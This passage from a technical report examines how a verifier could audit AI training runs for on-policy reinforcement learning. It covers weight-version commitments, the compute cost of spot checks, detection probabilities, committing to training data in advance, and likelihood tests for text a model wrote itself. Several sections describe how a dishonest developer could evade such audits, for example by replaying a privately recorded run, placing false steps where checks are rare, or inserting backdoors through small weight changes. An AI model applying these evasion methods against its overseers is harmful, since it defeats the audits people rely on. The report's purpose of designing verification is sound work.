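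The prover should commit to each version of the weights by publishing a hash when the trainer releases that version, before any machine generates text with it. This prevents the prover from later inventing a version to fit a rollout. The hash should cover the weights in the form the sampler uses, since some systems rearrange or compress them when sending them from the trainer to the sampler.

The network run by Templar Research already works with published versions. Its trainer releases a checkpoint about every six minutes, participants generate rollouts with it in the next window, and validators check those rollouts in the window after that. The trainer uses the rollouts while the validators are still checking them, so a false rollout can affect one window of training before anyone detects it. This delay matters less in an audit of the trainer, because the verifier can still reject the run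 afterwards.

A protocol can limit staleness and have the verifier test every permitted version. If the limit is eight updates, the verifier tests each token against nine versions and accepts the rollout if the tokens fit some plausible sequence of versions. This takes up to nine times the computation of a single-version check. It can catch text from an unrelated source without trusting the version labels, but it may not identify the exact version, which the verifier needs to check the importance weights.

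The storage estimates below are for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,000 updates. They assume 4,096 rollouts per update, as in INTELLECT-3. Each rollout uses four versions of the model, and recording each switch between versions takes 50 bytes. Storing the weight changes from one version to the next takes 108 MB, the average in the live run by Miahi and Belilovsky.

| Design | What the prover keeps | Storage |
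|---|---|---|
| Event log | Order of events, and ten full training checkpoints | 0.8 GB for the log, 840 GB for the checkpoints |
| Commitment to each version | 1,000 hashes, the first set of weights, and the changes | About 122 GB, instead of 14 TB for full copies |
| Staleness limit, tested during the run | The last nine versions | About 15 GB, instead of 126 GB for full copies |

The verifier can use an event log to recalculate the versions between checkpoints, but only with exact arithmetic, because noise would otherwise build up over 100 updates. If the verifier tests the staleness limit after the run, the prover has to keep every version, as in the second row. The savings from storing only changes were measured with Adam, so they might not carry over to INTELLECT-3, which used the Muon optimizer.

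All three designs also require the rollouts. If a rollout averages 30,000 tokens and each token takes 8 bytes for its ID and probability together, the rollouts take about 1 GB per update, or 1 TB for the run. If the prover stores only the changes between model versions, the versions take much less space than the rollouts.

### How stale on-policy data can be

If the limit were four updates, the example rollout would pass on its average staleness of 3.75 but fail on its first 9,000 tokens, which are five updates old. A rule about on-policy training therefore needs to specify whether its threshold applies to each token, each rollout or the whole batch.

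The number of updates is also a crude measure of staleness, because some updates change the policy more than others. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that, without corrections, the largest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between weight transfers. Ten small updates may therefore make data no staler than one update ten times as large. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes staleness that builds up during generation from staleness that builds up during waiting, and reduces the penalty for the former when the policy has drifted little on the text so far.

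Another measure is the effective sample size, which Piché and colleagues calculate from the importance weights $w_i$ of N samples:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i w_i^2}$$

Fully on-policy data has weights of 1 and an ESS of 1. Four samples with weights of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 have an ESS of 0.73, so they are worth about three on-policy samples. In PipelineRL, some tokens were about 50 updates old, yet the ESS was similar to that of a conventional run whose data was never more than seven updates old. The two runs would therefore look very different under a limit on the age of the oldest token but nearly the same under a limit on ESS.

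The threshold also depends on the purpose of the rule. Declaring a run on-policy requires a maximum staleness, while a rule against on-policy training would need a minimum, which a developer could meet by leaving rollouts in the buffer until they were old enough. In the AReaL experiment, training with no staleness limit still raised the score from 29.3 to 36.9, about 60 per cent of the gain from synchronous training. Some of that data was probably fresh, so the experiment doesn't show how much a minimum age would reduce the gain, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on old rollouts can be effective.

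## What spot checks cost when most of the compute goes to rollouts

Choi and colleagues point out that a government that repeated every training run in full would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. A verifier therefore checks a sample, and the compute this takes depends on which parts of a reinforcement learning step it repeats.

### Operations and GPU-hours

A common way to estimate compute is to count arithmetic operations. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the gradient adds about 4N, so training on a token takes about 6N. Sampling a token takes 2N, the same as processing a recorded one. These figures leave out attention, which needs more operations as the text gets longer.

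By this count, training on a rollout takes three times as many operations as generating it. Generation still tends to take longer, because the model writes one token at a time and the card has to read every weight from memory for each one. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's H800 can perform 989.5 trillion operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes, or about 295 operations per byte. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so a card that generates a single rollout does one operation per byte and leaves over 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity idle. To use all of it, the card would have to generate about 295 rollouts at once, and their key-value caches would all have to fit in its memory. By contrast, when the card scores a recorded text or computes a gradient, it reads each weight once for thousands of tokens.

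Uneven rollout lengths waste more time. In *EfficientRollout* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model finished 99 per cent of a batch within 30 seconds but needed about 123 seconds for the last rollout. This idle time is included in GPU-hours but not in operation counts. A verifier that regenerates rollouts after the run can avoid some of the waste by starting on another recorded step while the longest rollouts finish.

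### How much of a run goes to rollouts

The measured share of time spent on rollouts ranges from about half to more than nine-tenths. The lowest figure in the table comes from *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), which replayed prompts and answer lengths from a log of commercial traffic. The highest comes from *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used models that wrote long chains of reasoning. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) covers a much smaller model, and *PEARL* (2026) covers agents that repair software.

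| Source | Model and system | Task | Rollouts' share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | Qwen3-32B, synchronous AReaL, 16 Ascend processors | Replayed traffic log | 49%, or 58% with lengthened answers |
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO, four A40 cards | Problems with checkable answers | At least 50% |
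| He and colleagues | 32-billion-parameter models, veRL with GRPO | Answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 91% for mathematics, 84% for code |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 32 H800 cards | SWE-bench (software repair) | 54% for generating text, 15% for starting environments |
| *PEARL* | Qwen3-8B | SWE-bench | 81.8% |

The last figure understates rollouts' share of the GPU-hours, because rollouts had four times as many GPUs as training. If each group of GPUs is counted only while it is working, rollouts took about 95 per cent of the GPU-hours.

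The share also changes during a run. In one run by He and colleagues, the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps, so checking a late step would take far more compute than checking an early one.

### Four checks compared

The verifier can regenerate the rollouts, score the recorded tokens in one pass, repeat the gradient step, or repeat the environment's work. The table below estimates how long each check takes as a percentage of the original step's time. The scoring figures are derived rather than measured, assuming that a scoring pass takes a third as long as a gradient step on the same tokens because it needs a third of the operations and uses the hardware about as efficiently.

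| Check | Small model, presumably short answers (*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*) | Long mathematical reasoning (He and colleagues) | Coding agent (Gao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the rollouts again | At least 50 | 91 | 54 |
| Scoring recorded tokens | At most 17 | At most 3 | About 8 |
| Repeating the gradient step | At most 50 | At most 9 | 23 |
| Repeating the environment's work | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | At least 15 |

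For short answers, generating and training take about the same amount of compute. For long reasoning, regenerating the output takes at least ten times as much compute as any other check. If the verifier scores the recorded tokens instead, the gradient step becomes the check that uses the most compute in all three columns.

Generating thus takes at least 30 times as much compute as scoring in the second column but only about seven times as much in the third. Published figures vary as widely. Jaghouar and colleagues describe verification as up to 100 times faster than generation. *SPEC-RL* (2025) scores old rollouts to reuse them in training. It reports about 20 seconds for scoring with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 768 seconds for ordinary generation with an 8-billion-parameter one. Scaled up to the larger model, scoring would take roughly 94 seconds, an eighth of the generation time.

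For agents, the environment can take more time than everything else. Gao and colleagues measured an average step of 366 seconds when all environments started properly and 513 seconds when some timed out. In the slower steps, starting environments took up 78 per cent of the rollout time. In production, such timeouts occurred about once in ten steps. A verifier could prepare the software in advance and run it on CPUs, so the environments would mostly add waiting time rather than GPU-hours. But the verifier would need strong isolation because it would be running code written by a model it doesn't trust. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that more strongly isolated environments take longer to start.

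Judge models use little compute by comparison. Gao and colleagues reserved four of their 32 GPUs for a judge with 7 billion parameters and found them busy 7.4 per cent of the time. That is equivalent to about 0.3 of a GPU in constant use, so a verifier who scored the rollouts in bulk would need roughly 1 per cent of the run's GPU time.

Spot-checking the gradient step also requires storage. A full training checkpoint of a model with 7 billion parameters is about 84 GB, so saving one at each of 5,000 steps would take about 420 TB.

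### Rollouts that never reach the optimizer

Many systems draw more rollouts than they train on. DAPO, for example, discards every prompt whose rollouts all earned the same reward. If a policy solves a prompt with probability p, it needs on average

$$\mathbb{E}[N \mid p] = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

attempts to produce at least one success and one failure, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). That is 3 attempts for p = 0.5, about 10 for p = 0.1 and 100 for p = 0.01 or 0.99. Discards also become more common as the model improves, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows. With 16 rollouts per prompt, a policy that solves a prompt 90 per cent of the time gets all 16 right in 19 per cent of groups. At 99 per cent, it gets them all right in 85 per cent of groups.

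Templar Research generates three to four times as many rollouts as its trainer can use, and *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports up to three to nine times as many samples for each batch. Discarding the extra rollouts saves training time but not generation time. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), dropping the uninformative groups made the training phase 32 per cent faster but saved no rollout compute.

The verifier also has to check discarded rollouts, or the prover could hide the ones it disliked. Let N be the number of model parameters and D the number of tokens drawn for each token that reaches the optimizer. Per trained token, the gradient step still takes 6N operations, while scoring every drawn token takes 2ND. The two are equal at D = 3, and scoring takes more when D is larger.

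Jaghouar and colleagues kept sampling until they had a full batch of rollouts with non-zero advantages, and spent about 4.5 times as many operations on generation as on training. That ratio gives D = 13.5 by the simple count, which ignores attention and other overheads. Scoring all the rollouts in such a run would take 27N operations per trained token, so the verifier would have to spot-check the discarded rollouts too.

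### The chance of catching a false step

Suppose that a fraction f of the recorded steps are false, meaning that the record does not match what the prover did, and that a full check always exposes a false step. As with the values sampled for a zero-knowledge proof, k independent random checks all miss with probability $(1-f)^k$, so

$$P(\text{detection}) = 1 - (1-f)^k$$

If a fraction f = 1 per cent of the steps are false and the verifier checks 300 steps, it has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false step. As a rule of thumb, 95 per cent detection takes 3/f checks, so it would take about 3,000 if only one step in a thousand were false.

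The formula does not include the length of the run, so checking 300 steps covers 6 per cent of a 5,000-step run but only 0.03 per cent of a million-step run. Spot checks therefore suit long runs whose steps take little compute, whereas reinforcement learning often has few steps, each of which takes a lot of compute. Miahi and Belilovsky trained for 400 steps, of which 1 per cent is four. Even a verifier who never picked the same step twice would have to check 211 of the 400 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four.

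For the coding agent in the table, the three faster checks together take about 46 per cent as long as a training step. Applying them to 300 of 5,000 steps would take about 2.8 per cent of the run's time, or 5.5 per cent if the verifier regenerated the rollouts instead of scoring them. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one step's rollouts typically take 15 to 20 minutes with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Regenerating the rollouts for 300 steps would therefore take 75 to 100 hours on a cluster like the original.

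The comparison with a million-step run also assumes that the prover falsifies a fixed share of the steps, which would be 10,000 in that run. If the prover needed only 50 false steps, f would be 0.005 per cent, and 300 checks would have only a 1.5 per cent chance of finding one.

### A few rollouts from every step

The verifier can check individual rollouts, so it does not have to use all its compute on a few complete steps. Suppose each of the 5,000 steps has 512 rollouts and 50 of the steps contain false rollouts.

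| What the verifier checks | Rollouts checked | Chance of detection if 51 of the 512 rollouts in each false step are false | Chance of detection if only one is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rollout in 300 random steps | 153,600 | 95% | 95% |
| One random rollout in every step | 5,000 | 99.5% | 9% |
| 31 random rollouts in every step | 155,000 | Almost 100% | 96% |

If a tenth of the rollouts in each false step are false, checking one rollout from every step is more likely to detect them than checking every rollout in 300 steps, and it takes about a thirtieth of the work. If each false step has only one false rollout, spreading the same number of rollout checks across more steps barely changes the chance of detection.

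These figures assume that the test makes no mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest rollouts, it would flag about 50 of the 5,000, and the verifier would have to examine those more closely, for instance by repeating their generation exactly. The verifier would also need every version of the weights.

Templar Research samples participants, rollouts and, occasionally, token positions within a rollout. Sampling positions saves less compute than it might seem to, because the model still has to process all the text before the last position checked.

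The verifier can't replay only part of an update, because the recorded weight change depends on the whole batch. A sensible audit would probably score a few rollouts from every step and repeat the full gradient update for only some of the steps. For math problems graded by a fixed rule, it could also recompute every reward, because comparing 2.56 million short answers takes very little compute.

### False steps that matter more than others

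If the prover needs only one false step, a verifier who checks 300 of 5,000 steps at random has a 6 per cent chance of finding it. With ten false steps, the chance of finding at least one is 46 per cent. How serious this is depends on whether a few steps or rollouts can determine what the model learns.

Models often make most of their progress early in the run. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* found that the first pass through a set of mathematics problems could produce about 80 per cent of the final improvement in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

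Influence is also uneven within a batch. In *Shuffle-R1* (2025), which trained models on images and text, most advantages were close to zero and the meaningful updates came from a few rollouts. The GRPO formula can cause this. If one of 16 rollouts succeeds, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the others has −0.26, so the success has as much total weight as the 15 failures together. Within a rollout, unlikely tokens have the most influence. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found that a token's gradient is roughly proportional to one minus its probability, so a token with probability 0.1 has about 90 times the gradient of one with probability 0.99.

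None of this shows that a handful of steps can decide the outcome of a whole run. The closest evidence is in *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which estimated how removing one training sample would change the policy after later updates, mostly using simulated control tasks and PPO. In a spacecraft-landing game, some samples looked harmful at first but helped in the long run. The samples with the largest immediate effect are therefore not always the ones that matter in the end.

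Liu and colleagues also checked their estimates by retraining two simulated robots without some of the data, over two rounds of training. The estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.2 with the retraining results, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler method that ignores later updates. A verifier could use such estimates to choose some of its checks, but they are too weak to establish where a decisive false step must be. Including a sample's effect on the rollouts the policy later generated hardly changed the correlation, though two rounds leave little time for that effect to build up.

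The verifier can still do better than choosing uniformly. If it uses half of its 300 checks on the first 500 steps, it checks 30 per cent of those and 3.3 per cent of the rest. Within a batch, it can choose rollouts in proportion to the size of their advantages, recomputed from the rewards. The single success among 16 rollouts would then have a 50 per cent chance of selection instead of 6 per cent. If the concern is one skill, the verifier could favour prompts related to it, because *Behavior Injection* (2025) finds that the effect of a training step on a target task depends mainly on the share of correct rollouts and on how similar the gradients of the training task and the target task are.

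A prover who knows how the verifier chooses which steps to check can put false steps where checks are rare. Fang and colleagues describe such an attack on verifiers who check only the largest updates. Some checks must therefore remain uniformly random. Measuring the distances between checkpoints would expose a single huge update but not a small one. Choi and colleagues warn that small weight changes could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and that their own tests would miss it.

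## Fixing the training data in advance to exclude on-policy learning

Spot checks test a sample of a run's steps. To show that no step at all used on-policy data, a verifier needs an argument that covers the whole run, and an early commitment to the data seems to supply one:

1. The prover commits to its training data before the run starts.
2. It cannot change the data afterwards.
3. Every update uses only the committed data.
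4. On-policy data at step t come from the weights $W_t$, which do not exist until step t.
5. Therefore no update uses on-policy data.

Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues come closest. In their design, a developer can promise before training that the run will contain no reinforcement learning phase, and every later proof must be consistent with that promise. But the proofs check the promise against the structure of the committed training procedure, so they would presumably expose a procedure that generates and scores text and miss a dataset of old rollouts.

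### Setting the order of the data

The proof-of-training-data protocol of Choi and colleagues derives a random seed from the dataset itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here H is a hash function, the $d_i$ are the training examples, and ∘ joins strings. The prover picks $s_{\text{rand}}$, a 32-bit number, so that it can repeat an experiment with different seeds. Public random-number generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The protocol uses this to defend against made-up data, because changing one character of one example gives the prover a new seed, and therefore different starting weights and a different data order.

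Tying the seed to the dataset also makes it harder to include on-policy data. Suppose a prover computes the whole run in advance, samples text from $W_{500}$ and adds that text to the dataset. This changes the dataset's hash and therefore the seed, so the new run starts from different weights and never passes through the old $W_{500}$.

However, the prover can calculate the seed before anyone else sees the dataset, so it can try many. A set of ten items has 3.6 million possible orders, and about 1,200 of the 4.3 billion values of $s_{\text{rand}}$ would produce any particular one. With 15 items, the chance that even one value works falls to 0.3 per cent, but the prover can add a comma to an example and try another 4.3 billion. Choi and colleagues claim protection only for datasets too large for such a search. Even with those datasets, a prover might settle for an order close to the one it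 wants.

The verifier can prevent the search by adding its own random number to the seed after the prover has published the dataset's hash. The run must then have started after the prover received this number, because the training order depends on it. As with sampling seeds, the prover would also have to register each run before starting it.

Published designs use the verifier's randomness for other purposes. In the proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer writes the shuffling seed into its own secret description of the procedure, and the verifier's random choices determine only what to test. Su and colleagues let the auditors work out the full schedule of batches before training starts, and draw the intervals to audit after the provider has committed to its checkpoints. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also binds the trainer to its data beforehand, citing the weaknesses of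 proof-of-learning. For the argument against on-policy data, the sequence should be:

1. The prover publishes hashes of the data, the training code and any existing starting weights.
2. The verifier supplies the random number that sets the order.
3. The prover trains and commits to its checkpoints.
4. The verifier chooses which segments to check.

Choi and colleagues' memorisation test takes little compute, but it can show only whether the prover trained on an example in the right segment. A prover could rearrange the examples within a segment unnoticed unless the verifier replayed that segment. The protocol requires only two checkpoints per pass through the data, so segments could be long enough for a prover to rearrange many examples.

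### Where the premises can fail

The hash stops the prover from changing the data after committing to it. But the prover could commit to the prompts alone and use a training function that generates and scores the answers during the run. The run would then be ordinary reinforcement learning, even though every input to it was in the commitment. The verifier therefore has to confirm that the committed items are complete texts and that the code only calculates a loss on them.

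The verifier must also confirm that the prover added nothing. Liu and Sharma tested this with the hash-chained record described earlier. By checking 1 per cent of updates, they almost always detected added, omitted and substituted sequences, in any amount that earlier research had found sufficient for a poisoning attack. They assume the trainer cannot forge the behaviour of a protected program that runs alongside training. Their record commits to each batch only when that batch's update begins, so on its own it would not exclude on-policy data. To exclude such data, a verifier could combine the record with a commitment to the whole dataset before the run.

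The premise about when weights exist is false at step 0 if training starts from an existing checkpoint, because the prover can sample rollouts from that checkpoint and commit to them before training begins. The first batch is exactly on-policy, and the next few are nearly so. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with 16 updates on each set of rollouts, and a test accepted 80 to 95 per cent of the tokens as still effectively on-policy. But accuracy fell as the number of updates rose from 4 to 16. A run that starts from random weights avoids the problem, because those weights produce gibberish.

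### A recorded run presented as a dataset

The hardest case for the argument is a developer that first does the reinforcement learning in private, saving every rollout with its advantage. It later commits to the saved rollouts as a fixed dataset, then starts the declared run from the same initial weights and uses the same batches in the same order.

With exact arithmetic, the first update produces the same weights as it did in the private run, so the second batch is again used to update the weights that generated it, and the same holds for every later batch. Every batch is on-policy even though the dataset was complete before the declared run began. If the private run trained only on rollouts that passed some test, and weighted them equally, the declared run doesn't need advantages and looks like ordinary training on text.

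If the verifier shuffles the data randomly, the declared run can't repeat the private run exactly. Suppose the private run had 5,000 steps with 512 rollouts each. After shuffling, each batch of 512 mixes rollouts from all stages of that run. On average, fewer than one of them comes from the private run's step with the same number or the eight steps before it. The declared run's weights soon differ from the private run's, and the rollouts become off-policy for the declared run. How far the two runs diverge depends on where they start.

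Runs that start **from random weights** should diverge widely. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity diminished rapidly as training went on. Choi and colleagues argue informally that the random starting weights add a second obstacle. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the model's outputs. A layer of 20 units therefore has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ equivalent arrangements, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. A prover who wants to end near the recorded weights has to reach the same arrangement. The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, which is not true of every network.

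Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) came close to testing a recorded run in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using agents that play Atari games. They trained a passive agent on an active agent's batches, in the same order but from different random starting weights. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of situations on average. The performance gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50 per cent.

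The protection is weaker when training starts from an existing checkpoint. The starting weights are known, so the seed sets only the order of the data, and the hidden units are arranged the same way in both runs. The sensitive early phase that Kwok and colleagues describe is probably also over.

The low learning rates of reinforcement learning weaken the protection further. For plain gradient descent, swapping two successive batches A and B changes the resulting weights by approximately

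$$\eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A - H_A\,g_B)$$

where η is the learning rate, and g and H are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives for each batch. The updates themselves are proportional to η, so order matters less, relative to the total movement, when the learning rate is low.

The arithmetic policy from earlier, starting at θ = 0, shows how much the order of batches can matter. Suppose one batch rewards a 56 with an advantage of +1 and another penalises a 54 with an advantage of −1. At a learning rate of 1, θ ends at 1.12 if the reward comes first and 0.88 if the penalty does, a gap of 24 per cent of the average movement. At a learning rate of 0.01, the gap is 0.25 per cent. Small differences can still build up over thousands of steps, and Adam complicates the calculation. Nobody appears to have replayed a recorded reinforcement learning run of a language model in random order and measured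 where it ended.

### Learning from rollouts that never change

Even if the declared run diverges, it may still learn from the rewards. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) sampled eight answers to each of about 40,000 prompts and then ran GRPO on those answers alone, without generating any more. It compared four batch sizes, each for one pass through the data:

| Prompts per batch | Updates | Average score on five mathematics tests |
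|---|---|---|
| 256 | 157 | 41.9 |
| 128 | 314 | 42.6 |
| 64 | 629 | 43.8 |
| 32 | 1,259 | 44.2 |

The longest run had the highest score, even though its answers were more than 1,200 updates old by the end. This suggests that the benefit of more updates can outweigh the harm from training on old answers, though the figures do not measure the gain over the untrained model.

Two results, however, suggest that training on old or fixed data can fail. In *BAPO* (2025), GRPO became less stable as its data got older, and clipping removed more tokens. Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained agent's weights into a passive agent, then continued training the copy on games played by the frozen original. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. Their agents estimate the value of every available action and choose the one with the highest estimate, so they can fail by overestimating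 actions that are rare in the data. GRPO has no such value estimates and limits how far each token's probability can move, which may be why it works better with fixed data.

The evidence therefore suggests that putting the data in a random order can make on-policy data off-policy without preventing reinforcement learning, at least for language models that start from a good checkpoint.

### Borderline methods

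A rule against reinforcement learning has to account for several methods that learn from scores or comparisons but use stored text. The classifications below are based on how each method works, except where a source is named.

**Answers sampled once and filtered by reward.** Training only on the answers that a rule keeps is a policy gradient with that rule as the reward, as shown earlier. If the starting model wrote the answers, the first update is on-policy and later updates are increasingly off-policy. The developer can sample and filter all the answers before committing to the dataset, so the commitment does not exclude this method.

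Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list direct preference optimization as a form of reinforcement learning, while Lambert classes it as off-policy by default. Under either description, the commitment allows the method because a developer can store the preference pairs in advance. If the current model generates new pairs during the run, the method is on-policy and the commitment excludes it.

**Per-example weights.** The weights in ordinary PPO depend on the current policy, but some methods use weights that don't. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) weights each answer by its probability under a fixed target distribution divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Neither probability changes during training, so a prover could calculate such weights in advance and commit to them along with the text. Training remained largely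 stable with up to 24 updates on the same rollouts. Training with these weights is off-policy learning from reward, which the commitment does not exclude.

The verifier could require a loss that weights every token equally. But a prover can imitate a weight of 3 by including three copies of an example, so the verifier would also have to look for duplicates. Copies cannot imitate a negative weight, which trains the model to make an answer less likely.

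Choi and colleagues extend their protocol to a developer who receives one dataset after another and trains on each before seeing the next. The prover hashes each new dataset and derives a new training order from the hash. This extension allows the current model to generate the next dataset. If it did so each time, the first update of every round would be on-policy.

With enough rounds, this becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. A run of 4,096 updates could have four rounds of 1,024 updates or 4,096 rounds of one. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* varied the number of rounds at this length and concluded that occasional new samples are still important. Choi and colleagues require each dataset to have too many possible orders to search, but this would not help much, because a single batch of 512 rollouts meets the requirement. A verifier would instead have to require commitments to all the datasets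 before the first round, or set a minimum number of updates per round.

| Method | Status | Does a commitment to all data before the run exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the current model during the run | On-policy | Yes |
| Recorded run, replayed exactly | On-policy | Only if the verifier sets the order |
| Recorded run in random order | Off-policy | No |
| Answers from the starting model, filtered by reward | On-policy at the first update, then off-policy | No |
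| Stored preference pairs | Off-policy, or not reinforcement learning under a narrower definition | No |
| Stored answers with fixed weights based on reward | Off-policy | No, unless the verifier also restricts the loss |
| Rounds in which the latest model writes the next dataset | On-policy at the start of each round | Yes, but not if the prover may commit round by round |

### The burden on ordinary training

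Hashing a dataset takes little computation, and Choi and colleagues' protocol changes the training software only slightly. The main drawback is that the developer can't change its plans. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking completed training runs, rejects fixing the procedure in advance because research on automated machine learning treats the configuration and training procedure as an open search problem. Instead, it commits to each epoch's checkpoints as the run proceeds. Three common practices would cause particular difficulty.

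**Changing the data mixture.** A developer may want more code or mathematics halfway through a run. It could commit to a larger pool of data and choose among several declared mixtures as training proceeds. But a dishonest developer could then sort the data from a recorded run into 20 groups by stage and switch from each to the next, roughly restoring the original order. Setting the schedule of mixtures before the run would be safer, but the developer could no longer adjust the mixture in response to how training goes.

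**Filtering by current loss.** Some developers skip examples that the model already predicts well or cannot yet learn from. This makes the choice of data depend on the current weights, and a suitable filter can recreate on-policy data from a fixed pool. Suppose the pool contains 50 answers of 56 and 50 of 54, and the current policy gives 56 with a probability of 60 per cent. A filter that keeps every 56 and two-thirds of the 54s leaves the answers in a ratio of 60 to 40, just as the policy would have produced them. More generally, if the prover keeps each text y with probability

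$$k(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{C\,q(y)}$$

where q is the distribution that produced the pool and C is large enough to keep k(y) at or below 1, the texts that remain follow the current policy $\pi_\theta$. With long texts, the filter would soon discard almost everything, because the two distributions differ at so many tokens. A verifier could still allow filtering by the loss of a small frozen model, since the prover could apply that filter before the run.

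**Adding synthetic data.** A developer could commit to synthetic data that another model wrote before the run, but could not generate more in response to a weakness that appeared during training. A verifier also could not easily distinguish such data from recorded rollouts. Restricting who supplies the data could avoid that problem. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would collect training data and check that participating developers used nothing else. The trust is meant to give the public more control over AI, but it would also keep a developer from inserting its own rollouts. Developers could lose substantial benefits under this restriction. The paper cites research in which model-generated feedback improved on human feedback alone and synthetic text provided much of the benefit of human text in pretraining.

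### What the commitment excludes

In the strictest version, the prover commits to complete texts before the first update, the verifier sets their order, and nothing in the code selects texts using the current weights. This prevents any update from learning from a fresh sample of a model that the run itself produced. The restriction can matter when the starting model rarely solves a type of problem. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, 320,000 stored answers have only a 27 per cent chance of containing at least one solution. An on-policy run could learn from easier problems first and then sample from the improved model, which might find solutions far more often.

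The commitment does not exclude learning from reward, because the developer can still filter or weight the starting model's answers by reward. It can also include solutions from an earlier reinforcement learning run, in which case the limit on rare solutions no longer applies. To rule out such solutions, the verifier would have to recognise text written by the developer's own models, or show that no undeclared run took place.

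## Likelihood tests for training data written by the model itself

A prover who hides rollouts in an ordinary dataset supplies no sampling seeds, so the verifier cannot check each token against the sampler's random numbers. The verifier can still load a checkpoint and compute the probability of every token in the training text. It can then test whether these probabilities are similar to those the checkpoint assigns its own output, and find which of several checkpoints fits the text best.

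### Surprisal minus entropy

A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats. The model's entropy at a position is the average surprisal of the tokens it would draw there. If $p_n$ is the model's distribution at position n, given all the text before it, the difference for the recorded token $y_n$ is

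$$X_n = -\log p_n(y_n) - H(p_n), \qquad H(p_n) = -\sum_y p_n(y)\log p_n(y)$$

If the model wrote the text, $X_n$ averages zero by the definition of entropy. Suppose the policy answers "What is 7 × 8?" with 56 60 per cent of the time and with 54 otherwise. The surprisals are 0.51 and 0.92 nats, and the entropy is 0.67 nats. Subtracting the entropy from each surprisal gives an $X_n$ of −0.16 for 56 and +0.24 for 54, which average to zero when weighted by 0.6 and 0.4.

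The argument holds at each position regardless of the preceding tokens, so the tokens need not be independent. If $X_n$ has a typical standard deviation of σ, the average over N tokens has a standard error of σ/√N. With a standard deviation of 1 nat, 10,000 tokens give a standard error of 0.01 nats, so a text that averages 0.05 nats is five standard errors from zero. The verifier can calculate the standard deviation from the model's own distributions.

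Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that the average converges to zero for long texts and tested this on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model's own text stayed within two standard deviations of zero. A magazine article and a text by ChatGPT were several standard deviations too surprising for Llama. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several standard deviations too predictable, because Llama had memorised them.

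Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, turned the same quantity into a test with proven bounds on its error rates. The bounds fall exponentially with the length of the text, but they are very cautious. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the formula requires tens of millions of tokens to guarantee a less than 1 per cent chance that the quantity strays from zero by 0.05 on a model's own text. The standard error suggests that a few thousand tokens would be enough.

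### Other text can also average zero

Suppose a different source, with distribution q, wrote the token. The average of $X_n$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[-\log p(y)] - H(p) = D(q\,\|\,p) + H(q) - H(p)$$

Here $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average amount by which q gives its own tokens a higher log-probability than p does. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. But the whole expression is also zero whenever the source is less random than the model by exactly $D(q\,\|\,p)$.

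For example, suppose the policy answers 56 half the time, 54 a quarter of the time and 63 a quarter of the time. Another source answers 56 half the time and 54 the other half. The divergence is 0.35 nats and the source's entropy is 0.69 nats. These add up to the policy's entropy of 1.04 nats, so the average is zero even though the source never writes 63.

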